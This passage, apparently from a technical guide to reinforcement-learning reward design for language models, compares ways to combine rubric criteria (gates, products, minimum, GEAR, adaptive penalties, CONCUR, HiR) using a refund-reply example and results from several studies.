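The three gates cover mistakes that would stop the company from sending the reply. A wrong date misleads the customer, a wrong order number may refer to another purchase, and a promised discount costs the company money. The company would still send a reply that was too long or had a flat apology.

If the errors are independent, a fully correct reply passes all three gates 0.99 × 1 × 0.96 = 95% of the time. Making the apology a gate would reduce this to 84%, which is a second reason to grade it instead.

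Making the apology a gate would also leave the model less to learn from. Suppose 30% of the starting model's replies pass the three gates. About 6% of groups of eight replies would then contain no passing reply. If the apology were a fourth gate with a mark of 6, and half of the replies that passed the other three reached it, that share would rise to 27%. If the mark were 7 and only a quarter reached it, the share would be 54%. As a graded criterion, the apology can start with a mark of 6, which the model often reaches, and move to 7, the lowest score that the support staff find acceptable.

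The discount check is the weakest gate, and the designer should read the replies it got wrong before training starts. The judge might be failing any reply that contains the word "discount", even if the reply politely refuses to give one. Rewording the judge's question could fix that. If it doesn't, the designer has to choose between failing 4% of good replies at this gate and scoring the criterion on a scale, which would let a reply that promises a discount keep part of its reward.

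## Choosing how the criteria are combined

The refund specification sorts the criteria into gates and graded criteria, but it does not yet combine their results into one reward. Multiplying pass-or-fail verdicts is the simplest option. When verifiers return scores between 0 and 1, there are many other ways to combine them, and these can rank the same answers differently.

### Three answers under six formulas

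Suppose a prompt has three criteria, and an answer passes each one by scoring 0.5 or more. Answer A scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), so it is excellent on two criteria but fails the third. Answer B scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and answer C scores (0.7, 0.7, 0.5), so both pass all three. The last column of the table shows the GRPO advantages if these three answers form a group.

| Form | Formula | A | B | C | Advantages of A, B, C |
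|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.633 | +0.71, −1.41, +0.71 |
| Hard AND | 1 if every sᵢ ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.41, +0.71, +0.71 |
| Product | s₁s₂s₃ | 0.081 | 0.216 | 0.245 | −1.39, +0.49, +0.90 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁s₂s₃)^(1/3) | 0.433 | 0.600 | 0.626 | −1.40, +0.55, +0.85 |
| Minimum | the lowest sᵢ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.39, +0.93, +0.46 |
| Gated mean | the mean if every sᵢ ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.633 | −1.41, +0.65, +0.76 |

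The mean makes A more likely and B less likely, although A fails a criterion and B passes all three. The means differ by only 0.033, but dividing by the standard deviation turns that gap into a full-sized advantage. The other five forms make A less likely by about the same amount, but they differ in how they rank B and C. The minimum ranks B higher because its weakest score is higher, while the product and the gated mean rank C higher.

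The forms also differ in which improvements they reward. Raising A's third score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.033 to the mean, 0.081 to the product and 0.1 to the minimum. It adds nothing under the hard AND or the gated mean, because A still fails. Raising A's first score from 0.9 to 1 also adds 0.033 to the mean, but only 0.009 to the product and nothing to the minimum. Like an AND reward, the product and the minimum therefore favour improving the weakest criterion, but they can still rank answers when none passes every criterion.

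The product lets high scores partly compensate for a low one. An answer with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) fails the third criterion, but its product of 0.243 is higher than B's 0.216. The product also shrinks as criteria are added, so thirty scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.04. GRPO removes most of this effect by dividing by the standard deviation. RLOO skips this division, so prompts with long rubrics would have less influence on training. The geometric mean ranks answers in the same order as the product and avoids the shrinking.

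The minimum never ranks A above B, but it doesn't reward improvement on any criterion except the weakest, and it is sensitive to noise. If the correct score on each of ten criteria is 7 out of 10 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the lowest score will average about 5.5, and which criterion receives it will be mostly luck.

### A soft AND for unbounded scores

Reward models usually return numbers with no upper or lower limit, which a designer cannot simply multiply. The sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), converts such a number to a value between 0 and 1. The designer first shifts each score so that 0 marks a borderline answer, then adds up the logarithms:

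R = log σ(r₁) + log σ(r₂) + … + log σ(r_K)

This sum is the logarithm of the product of the converted scores. If each σ(rᵢ) were the probability that the answer meets criterion i, and the criteria were independent, R would be the log-probability that it meets all of them. Raising rᵢ slightly increases R at a rate of 1 − σ(rᵢ) per unit. For answer A, that rate is 0.1 for each of the first two criteria and 0.9 for the third.

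The logarithm has no lower bound, so one answer with a score near zero can distort a whole group. Suppose a fourth answer, with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.001), is added to A, B and C. Under the plain product, A's advantage is −0.55. Under the sum of logarithms, the fourth answer lowers the average so much that A's advantage becomes +0.27, and training makes A more likely even though it fails. Adding a small constant to each converted score before taking the logarithm limits this effect.

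### Gates over a graded score

Several teams have combined gates with a graded score. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (*The Perfect Blend*, 2024) used such a reward to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Programs and language-model judges checked each answer against the constraints for its task, and an answer that broke any of them got 0. Any other answer got σ(r(answer) − r(baseline)), where r is a reward model's score and the baseline is a stored response to the same prompt.

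The sigmoid matters because raw reward-model scores can be negative. If two acceptable answers scored −1 and −2, setting a failed answer's reward to 0 would give it the highest reward in the group. After the sigmoid, every answer that meets the constraints scores above 0.

Xu and colleagues report gains over proximal policy optimisation (PPO) of 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2, a chat benchmark, and 12.5% on the harder Arena-Hard. PPO's coding scores dropped sharply partway through training, while their method's kept improving. But they also tailored the reward models, judges and optimiser settings to each type of task, so these gains do not measure the effect of the gate alone.

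*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* uses a softer gate for the search assistant of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. It has m "bottom-line" scores, for requirements such as factual grounding and correct format, and a set of quality scores for things like usefulness and brevity. The reward is

R = exp[(1/m) Σ log((sᵢ + δ)/(1 + δ))] × U

where the sum runs over the bottom-line scores, U is the weighted mean of the quality scores and δ is 0.01. If the third criterion in the earlier example is the only bottom-line one, the rewards are 0.098 for A, 0.362 for B and 0.353 for C.

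This gate weakens as bottom-line criteria are added, because the factor 1/m averages the penalty over all of them. If one criterion scores zero and any others get full marks, the answer keeps 1% of its quality score with one criterion, 21% with three and 46% with six. A well-written answer with an invented fact could therefore outscore a dull but accurate one. Leaving out the 1/m would fix this, since a single zero would always cut the reward to 1% of the quality score or less.

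The paper compared this gate with a weighted sum of the same scores on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Dimension | Before reinforcement learning | Weighted sum | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quality (bottom line) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Factual grounding (bottom line) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Format (bottom line) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Handling of queries | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
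| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better than the weighted sum on six of the seven dimensions, but the largest gain was in the use of evidence, which the gate does not protect. The paper says the weighted sum improved quality by sacrificing the bottom line, yet all three bottom-line scores were higher after training with the sum than before. The system that supplied the training reward also produced these scores. Human experts preferred the gated model's answers in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries. In a live test, users repeated their searches 2.81% less often, but that test compared the gated model with the one before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether a gate works better than a sum.

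A gate can also allow a limited number of partial failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks each criterion as essential or additional when training a model to answer questions about images. The reward is the weighted sum of all the scores, multiplied by a mask. The mask is 0 if any essential score is below 0.5, or if two or more are at least 0.5 but below 1. Otherwise it is 1. A second mask sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

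If only the third criterion is essential, this mask removes A and keeps B and C. If all three are essential, it also removes B and C, because each has three partial scores. The rule works much better for facts that are either right or wrong than for qualities that vary by degree.

Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion within a group before they apply the mask, so whether an answer passes depends partly on the other answers in its group. If a group's scores run from below the threshold to above it, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.6 in a group ranging from 0.4 to 1 is rescaled to 0.33 and fails, while an answer that scores 0.4 in a group ranging from 0 to 0.6 is rescaled to 0.67 and passes. A designer who wants a fixed standard should apply the mask to the original scores and stretch only the graded part.

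On three training sets, the full method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on the final answer alone. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. They reflect the combined effect of the rubrics, verifiers, stretching and mask, so the mask's own contribution is unknown.

The clearest test of a gate comes from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*. They trained agents to answer questions that require several linked web searches. The rubric for each question lists the facts an agent has to establish along the way. A fact counts only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The reward is

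R = (1 − α) × o + α × o × r

where o is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, r is the share of facts established, divided by the highest share in the group, and α is 0.3. A correct answer with no supporting evidence earns 0.7, a correct answer with the best evidence in its group earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with the rubric reward added for both right and wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on four search benchmarks.

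| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Correct answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Rubric reward for correct answers | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Rubric reward for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Without the gate, the agent finished below its starting point on every benchmark. Many groups early in training had few correct answers, or many attempts that ran out of space and scored 0. In those groups, wrong answers with some evidence scored above average, so training made them more likely. Li and colleagues found the same failure with partial credit in code.

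Removing the check that connects each fact to the final answer lowered average accuracy across the four benchmarks from 36.6 to 31.9, because the agent learned to find things that fitted single facts but were unrelated to its answer. Setting the weight α to 0.5 instead of 0.3 lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks.

The refund reply can use the same structure. If the three gates g₁, g₂ and g₃ are each 0 or 1, a suitable reward is

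R = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × (0.5 + 0.25 × length + 0.25 × apology)

Because of the constant 0.5, a correct reply that is too long and has a flat apology gets a higher reward than a reply with the wrong date. Without the constant, both would get 0.

### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria make sense only if another one holds. Explaining how the company calculated a refund date has little value if the date is wrong, and a weighted sum would reward the explanation anyway. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address this with a method called GEAR. Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric that links criteria to the ones they depend on. GEAR then lowers the score of a criterion when its prerequisites look unmet:

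qᵢ = pᵢ × ∏ⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, and the product runs over its prerequisites j. The factor λ is the share of the score that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the prerequisite is met. The reward is the weighted mean of the adjusted scores.

Suppose the third criterion is a strong prerequisite for the second. Answer A's second score then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.252, and its reward falls from 0.633 to 0.417. B gets 0.536 and C gets 0.540, so A no longer ties for first place.

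Lv and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with three seeds each, and averaged the results over medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The weighted sum scored 66.4 and 66.6, and GEAR scored 72.6 and 73.9. A version with hard gates on the same graph scored 64.0 and 64.1, below the weighted sum.

The hard gates in this study were unusually severe, so that last result is weaker evidence against hard gates than it looks. When a criterion and its prerequisite both scored at least 0.5, the gates kept only 19% of the dependent criterion's credit. A gate that opened at 0.5 would have kept all of it, unless another prerequisite had failed. The comparison therefore shows that gates that discard most of the valid credit do worse than a sum, but a more lenient gate might have done better.

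The graph itself clearly helped. The real graph reached a medical score of 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the weighted sum and 55.8 when Lv and colleagues rewired the graph's links at random. A much simpler option is to keep the weighted sum and write each condition into the criterion's own text. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. About half the benefit therefore comes from edits such as changing "explains how the date was calculated" to "gives the correct date and explains how it was calculated."

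### Changing the advantages instead of the reward

An answer that breaks a constraint can still get a positive advantage if its other scores are high and the penalty is too small. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, prevent this in creative writing by choosing a new penalty for each group. A reward model scores the quality of each text, and a judge decides whether it meets every constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit. The method then subtracts a penalty δ from every text that fails, with

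δ ≥ (n × v + n × γ − S)/(n − k)

where n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that fail, v is the highest quality score among the failures and S is the sum of all the quality scores. This puts every failing text at least γ below the group's new average. If all the texts fail, no such penalty exists, so the method discards the group.

In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, and the second fails a constraint. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, and the scores become 8, 4 and 3. The failing text gets an advantage of −0.46, but the third text, which met every constraint, gets −0.93, so training pushes it down twice as hard. A gate that set the failing text's score to 0 would have given it −1.11 and the third text −0.20. The adaptive penalty therefore suits tasks in which a bad text that follows the rules is worse than a good one that breaks them, and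 a gate is better if a constraint is essential.

Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. The constraints-only reward in the table is an AND reward.

| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of quality and constraints | 7.13 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
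| Adaptive penalty, without filtering | 7.34 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| Adaptive penalty, with filtering | 7.93 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

ComplexBench, like IFEval, measures instruction following. The AND reward produced the highest ComplexBench score and the worst writing, because it covered only the constraints. The adaptive penalty beat the average of the two signals on all three measures. But most of the gain in writing quality came from a filter that removes groups with little to learn from, such as those where all the texts score very high or very low. On three other models, the full method again beat the average on writing and IFEval, but it scored 1.6 points lower on ComplexBench with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

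Another approach is to standardise each component before adding them up. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, calculates

uᵢ = Σₖ wₖ × (rᵢₖ − mean of component k)/(standard deviation of component k)

for each answer i, with the means and standard deviations taken over the group. It then rescales these sums over the whole batch. This stops a component with a wide range of scores from drowning out the others, but it doesn't stop compensation. With equal weights, the three answers get +1.05 for A, −0.99 for B and −0.06 for C. A now wins outright, because standardising enlarges its modest lead on the first two criteria.

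A designer who uses GDPO therefore still needs a gate. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which each task has one primary score, such as whether a maths answer is correct. If the primary score is below 0.5, the gated scores cannot exceed it. If the third criterion is primary, the gate cuts A's first two scores to 0.1, and the sums become −3.42 for A, +1.59 for B and +1.83 for C.

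This gate affects only answers that fail. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, code, instruction following and writing, with a gated reward for short answers in every task and a gated quality score for writing. Removing all the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points but took 5.3 points off the score for writing, where those rewards had added information about quality.

The harm probably comes partly from groups in which every answer is correct. Those answers all get the same primary score, so only the length reward ranks them, and standardising makes a tiny difference in length score count as much as a large one. Suppose one of eight correct answers has a length score 0.01 below the others. Its sum is −2.47, which is lower than the −1.87 a wrong answer gets in a group with four correct and four wrong answers. By the end of training, every answer was correct in about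 16% of the maths groups.

Ordinary GRPO has the same problem with the refund reward. Suppose all eight replies pass the gates and have equally good apologies, but one runs to 151 words. It loses 2% of its length credit and gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone reply with the wrong date would get among seven perfect ones. Lowering the weight on length would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The designer could stop dividing by the standard deviation, or give length credit in steps of 25 words so that trivial differences disappear.

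Leng and colleagues propose CONCUR, which adjusts the standardised gated scores as little as possible to satisfy two rules. An answer with a higher primary score cannot get a lower gated score, and all answers with a perfect primary score get the same gated score, so the gated scores have no effect in a group where every answer is correct. In the three-answer example, B has a higher primary score than C but lower gated scores. CONCUR averages their gated scores, which changes the sums to +1.90 for B and +1.52 for C. On three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, CONCUR had a higher average score than seven other methods and training without the gated rewards.

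### Reweighting without a gate

A designer can also shift weight toward neglected criteria without making any of them compulsory. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, recalculate the weights for every group of answers. They estimate how nearly the group has mastered criterion k by averaging its scores on that criterion, counting the better answers somewhat more, and dividing by the maximum score. If the result is Pₖ, the new weight is proportional to

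wₖ × (1 − Pₖ + ε)²

where wₖ is the original weight and ε is a small constant. A simplified version with plain averages gives the third criterion in the example 72% of the weight and each of the others 14%. The rewards are then 0.33 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.56 for C, the same order as under the minimum. Unlike with the minimum, improving a strong criterion still earns a little.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights, a hard veto and a reward based on the lowest score. The table shows the average over six benchmarks. Both weighted sums started with equal weights.

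| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Hard veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Focal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Every model scored 3 to 4 points lower with the veto or the lowest score than with fixed weights. Most of these benchmarks measure general quality in chat, writing and medical advice, where strength in one area can reasonably make up for weakness in another. The averages do not show whether the veto reduced the failures it was meant to prevent.

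Reweighting cannot guarantee that an essential criterion holds. If most answers in a group pass the criterion, its weight falls, so the few that fail it lose less reward. This is acceptable for a criterion like tone, but not for one like a refund date.

### Matching the form to the task

Gates helped in the search experiments but hurt in those by Lv and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, perhaps partly because some checks were more reliable than others. Zhang and colleagues' gate depended on whether the final answer was correct, which a judge can decide by comparing it with a known answer. The gates that did worse depended at least partly on a judge's opinion of open-ended text, where an answer that is wrongly failed loses credit it deserved. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, so a designer should compare the chosen form with a weighted sum on the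 actual task.

A grouped AND can work for a long rubric that falls into a few natural parts, and POLPO's Pareto rankings remove the need to choose a formula. The other forms suit the following situations.

| Situation | Form | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strength on one criterion can fairly offset weakness on another | Weighted mean | The policy neglects hard criteria |
| No criterion is essential, but some lag behind | Weights that shift toward weak criteria | Weight moves away from a criterion that most answers pass |
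| Every criterion is essential, the checks are reliable and full passes are common | Hard AND | No signal when no answer passes |
| Every criterion matters, the scores are reliable and full passes are rare | Product or geometric mean | High scores can still offset a failure |
| The list is short and the worst flaw decides how useful the answer is | Minimum | Noise decides which criterion counts |
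| The scores come from reward models and have no limits | Sum of log-sigmoids with a small added constant | Badly placed zero points |
| A few criteria are essential and easy to check, and the rest concern quality | Gates times a constant plus graded credit | Tiny differences dominate when every answer passes the gates |
| An essential criterion has a noisy judge | Soft gate, without averaging over the gated criteria | Failing answers keep some reward |
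| A criterion has value only if another one holds | Condition written into the criterion, or GEAR | Missing or wrong links |
| Quality has no fixed scale, and broken rules are undesirable but not disastrous | Penalty that adapts to each group | Poor answers that follow the rules can rank below good ones that break them |

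## Keeping a learning signal when few answers pass everything

Under a hard AND, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers unless at least one passes every criterion, which is rare when there are many criteria. If a policy passes each of K independent criteria 70% of the time, its full-pass rate is P = 0.7^K, and the chance of at least one full pass in a group of G answers is 1 − (1 − P)^G.

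| Criteria | Full-pass rate | Groups of 8 with a full pass | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.168 | 77% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.028 | 20% | 37% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5% |

A group in which every answer passes gives no signal either, so the total share of no-signal groups is P^G + (1 − P)^G. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses this formula to explain why training stalls on hard maths problems, where the only criterion is the final answer. Before training, the paper's two Qwen2.5 models got no reward on 42% to 46% of the problems in MATH, and on about 80% of those in a harder set. One pass through the training data lowered these shares by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

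### What larger groups and correlated criteria change

To have a 90% chance of at least one full pass, a group needs 13 answers with five criteria, 81 with ten and about 2,900 with twenty. Larger groups don't raise the share of answers that pass everything, though. With ten criteria, 64 answers contain 1.8 full passes on average, whether they form one group for a single prompt or eight groups of eight for different prompts. On average, about 1.6 of the eight small groups have a signal, while the single large group gives at most one group with a signal. A designer with plenty of prompts therefore gets more usable groups by keeping them small, and large groups make sense mainly when particular hard prompts matter.

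*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model with a fraction reward, using groups of four and of eight answers. With the larger groups, the share of IFEval prompts on which every constraint was met rose from 58.2% to 62.4% for one model and from 55.0% to 58.5% for the other. Both models did slightly worse with the larger groups on FollowBench, another instruction-following benchmark.

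Positive correlation between criteria makes full passes much more common. Suppose half of a policy's answers are careful and pass each criterion 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and pass each one 50% of the time. The average pass rate per criterion is still 70%, and the correlation between any two criteria is only 0.19. But the full-pass rate for ten criteria rises from 2.8%, if the criteria were independent, to 17.5%. At that rate, 79% of groups of eight answers contain a full pass, compared with 39% when there are twenty criteria.

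The effect of correlation also depends on its source. If half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, with the same 90% and 50% pass rates, the full-pass rate is again 17.5%. But nearly all the full passes come from the easy prompts, and only 49% of groups contain a full pass. The designer should count the groups with a signal as well as the average number of full passes.

### Why an important criterion may give no signal

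Under GRPO, a criterion in a weighted sum affects the advantages only if some answers in the group pass it and others fail. If they all pass or all fail, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group's average removes that amount, whatever the criterion's weight.

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often all the answers in a group get the same result on a criterion. They sampled answers from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts, some with images and some from HealthBench, and had a judge check every criterion. Depending on the model and dataset, all the answers passed on 17% to 26% of the criteria and all failed on 20% to 33%. The weights people had assigned to the criteria were almost unrelated to whether the answers differed on them. About half the criteria with the highest weights gave no signal.

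Under an AND reward, a criterion that every answer passes multiplies each reward by 1 and does no harm, but one that every answer fails reduces every reward in the group to 0 and leaves no learning signal. If 20% to 33% of criteria were failed by every answer and were scattered at random, only 4% to 17% of prompts with eight criteria would have no such criterion. These criteria probably cluster on hard prompts, which would leave more prompts usable.

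Tyagi and colleagues also trained six models with an AND reward, using groups of 16 and three runs per model. All six finished within 0.2 points of where they started, both on the average rubric score and on the share of prompts with every required criterion met. A lack of full passes doesn't fully explain this, because two of the models already met every required criterion on 15% and 18% of the image prompts before training. Perhaps those passes came from a few easy prompts. The runs also had a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, but training those two models with a weighted-sum reward and the same penalty raised the share of prompts with every required criterion met by 3.2 and 2.3 points.

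The POW3R method multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor is higher when the answers differ more on that criterion. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with POW3R reached full success on 20.2% of the image prompts, compared with 17.9% when trained with fixed weights. With fixed weights that gave each category of criteria an equal share, the model reached 18.7%, so the new factors account for about two thirds of the gain. POW3R is still a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for failing one criterion by passing others.

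### Trouble in groups that differ only slightly

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues describe three faults in how GRPO standardises coarse rewards. It enlarges tiny differences, as with the 151-word reply. It gives no signal when all the rewards are equal, which happens much more often with an AND reward. It also discards the absolute level of the rewards, so four replies that meet 1, 1, 1 and 2 criteria get the same advantages as four that meet 4, 4, 4 and 5.

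Their repair adds a second advantage, measured from a fixed point instead of the group's average:

δ = 2√C × (r − 0.5)

where C is the number of criteria and r is the fraction passed. The method limits the size of both advantages, makes negative ones count more, and mixes them, with 20% of the weight on the fixed-point version. If all eight replies meet the same four of five criteria, δ is +1.34 for each, so training makes them all more likely even though they all fail the fifth. Putting an AND reward into the formula would give every reply −2.24 instead. That discourages all eight without favouring any of them.

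With groups of eight, adding the fixed-point advantage alone raised full success on IFEval by 2.3 points for one model and 4.0 for the other. On the researchers' own harder test set, one model gained 3.6 points and the other 0.1. Doubling the extra weight to 40% added little reward and moved the policy further from the starting model.

### Starting with a better model or easier prompts

Under an AND reward, small improvements on each criterion can greatly increase the share of answers that pass everything. With ten criteria, raising each pass rate from 70% to 80% increases the full-pass rate from 2.8% to 10.7%, and the share of groups of eight answers with at least one full pass from 20% to 60%. A designer can try to get this improvement by fine-tuning the model on good example answers before reinforcement learning starts.

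Fine-tuning results vary widely. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GPT-5's answers to their training prompts, and its accuracy on MulDimIF rose from 35.8% to 66.9%. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) used the same prompts and starting model but took its answers from Gemini 3 Pro, and accuracy rose only from 35.4% to 36.5%. Both studies used the fine-tuned models as baselines and did not train them further with an AND reward. Besides the cost of the examples, fine-tuning can damage other abilities, as the medical study found with exam questions.

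Removing constraints from the prompts also raises the full-pass rate. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) splits each prompt with five constraints into five versions. The first version has only the first constraint, the second has the first two, and so on. If the policy passed each constraint independently 70% of the time, the full-pass rates would be 70%, 49%, 34%, 24% and 17%, so it would often pass the shorter versions in full before it reached the complete prompt.

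The experiment used a fractional reward, so it tests splitting but not its use with an AND reward. Training without splitting lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on five benchmarks by 1.9 to 4.0 points. Splitting also produced about five times as many prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

Splitting suits an AND reward because the policy must still satisfy every constraint in a version to earn the reward. But the first constraint appears in all five versions and the last in only one, so the order affects how much the policy practices each. A designer could put essential or difficult constraints first, or shuffle the order between prompts. The policy also has to train on the full prompts eventually, since some constraints are difficult only in combination.

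### Sampling more selectively

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops groups whose answers all get the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This leaves the AND reward unchanged, but it doesn't give the dropped groups a signal. If 20% of groups have a signal, filling a batch takes about five times as many answers. With twenty criteria that each pass 70% of the time, it takes about 157 times as many. These extra answers take a lot of compute. In one ordinary training run in *Rubrics to Tokens*, generating answers took 1,161 of 1,393 GPU hours, or 83%.

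When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, DAPO averaged 24.6% over six benchmarks and ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%. DAPO changes other parts of GRPO too, so this is only weak evidence about resampling. It takes less compute to drop the prompts that never earn a reward in a short pilot run, as Zeng and colleagues did. The policy is then not trained on the hardest prompts, so the designer should test them again later.

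Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tried to make the answers within a group differ more by varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In a group of four, they sampled at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, without generating extra answers. With groups of four, full success improved by up to 3.4 points across two models and three benchmarks, and it never fell. With groups of eight, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points.

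Varying the temperature can also make the policy less diverse over time and move it further from its starting point. This may be because low-temperature answers tend to be safer, so training keeps favouring the answers the model already preferred. The researchers also used a fraction reward here. Under an AND reward, varying the temperature can help only if at least one temperature produces an answer that passes every criterion.

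### Rewriting the prompt to fit the answer

A reply that fails only because it omits the refund date would pass if the prompt hadn't asked for one. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in HiR (Hindsight instruction Replay), which adapts an older technique from robot training. For each prompt, the policy writes six answers. HiR picks two that failed, deletes from the prompt the constraints each one missed, and gives each answer a reward of 1 under its shortened prompt. The original answers stay in the batch with their AND rewards.

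The same reply therefore counts as a failure under one prompt and a success under another. Training makes it less likely when the prompt requires a date and more likely when it doesn't, which may help the policy connect the instruction to what was missing. HiR selects failed answers by the entropy of the model's word choices, a measure of uncertainty, and by the fraction of constraints the answers met. The fraction gets more weight as training goes on.

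The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each trained model met every constraint.

| Model | IFEval, AND | IFEval, fraction | IFEval, HiR | MulDimIF, AND | MulDimIF, fraction | MulDimIF, HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.6 |

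HiR beat the AND reward for all three models on all seven benchmarks, by 1.3 to 8.6 points. The largest gain was on MulDimIF, which also supplied some of the training prompts. Replaying failed answers at random gave much of the same benefit. On MulDimIF, random replay scored 83.3, 78.1 and 79.8, and HiR's more careful selection of answers added only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

HiR needs constraints that can be deleted from the prompt without spoiling it. It also trains on answers that the policy wrote for a different prompt, so the optimiser's cap on update size discards more tokens. It cannot show the policy how to meet a criterion that no answer meets. If no answer contains a correct date, every rewritten prompt will leave out the date requirement.

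### Giving credit to individual words

A near miss usually contains a lot of good text and one mistake. *Rubrics to Tokens* trains a second model to predict which tokens matter for each criterion. Those tokens get a positive score if the answer passes the criterion and a negative score if it fails. The method standardises the scores within the answer, averages them over the criteria, and adds half of the result to the usual advantage. If a reply promises a discount, those words can then get a penalty even when every reply in the group failed.

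This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 points over the AND reward alone for three models on four benchmarks. Running the extra model added 8.5% to GPU time, and it also has to be trained on labelled examples. The extra model must be accurate too. When the researchers gave tokens random weights instead, one model's IFEval score fell to 70.4, below the 83.0 it reached with the AND reward alone.

The method is less useful for omissions, because a missing refund date has no tokens to penalise. In one of the paper's examples, an answer should have begun with "My Answer:" but left out "My", and the model found almost no relevant tokens. The method also gives little signal on a word limit, because every token matters about equally, so standardising the scores within the answer cancels them out.

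*Rubrics to Tokens* and the HiR study used the same training data but got opposite results for the baselines. The fraction reward beat the AND reward in 17 of 21 comparisons in the HiR study, but the AND reward won 9 of 12 in *Rubrics to Tokens*. The studies used different optimisers and judges, and the fraction-reward run on Llama became unstable in *Rubrics to Tokens*. These details seem to affect which reward does better as much as how often answers pass.

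### Scoring the steps when every answer fails

For maths, a process reward model can score each step of a solution. Such models make mistakes, so Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses one only when every answer in a group is wrong. In all other groups, the final answers alone determine the update.

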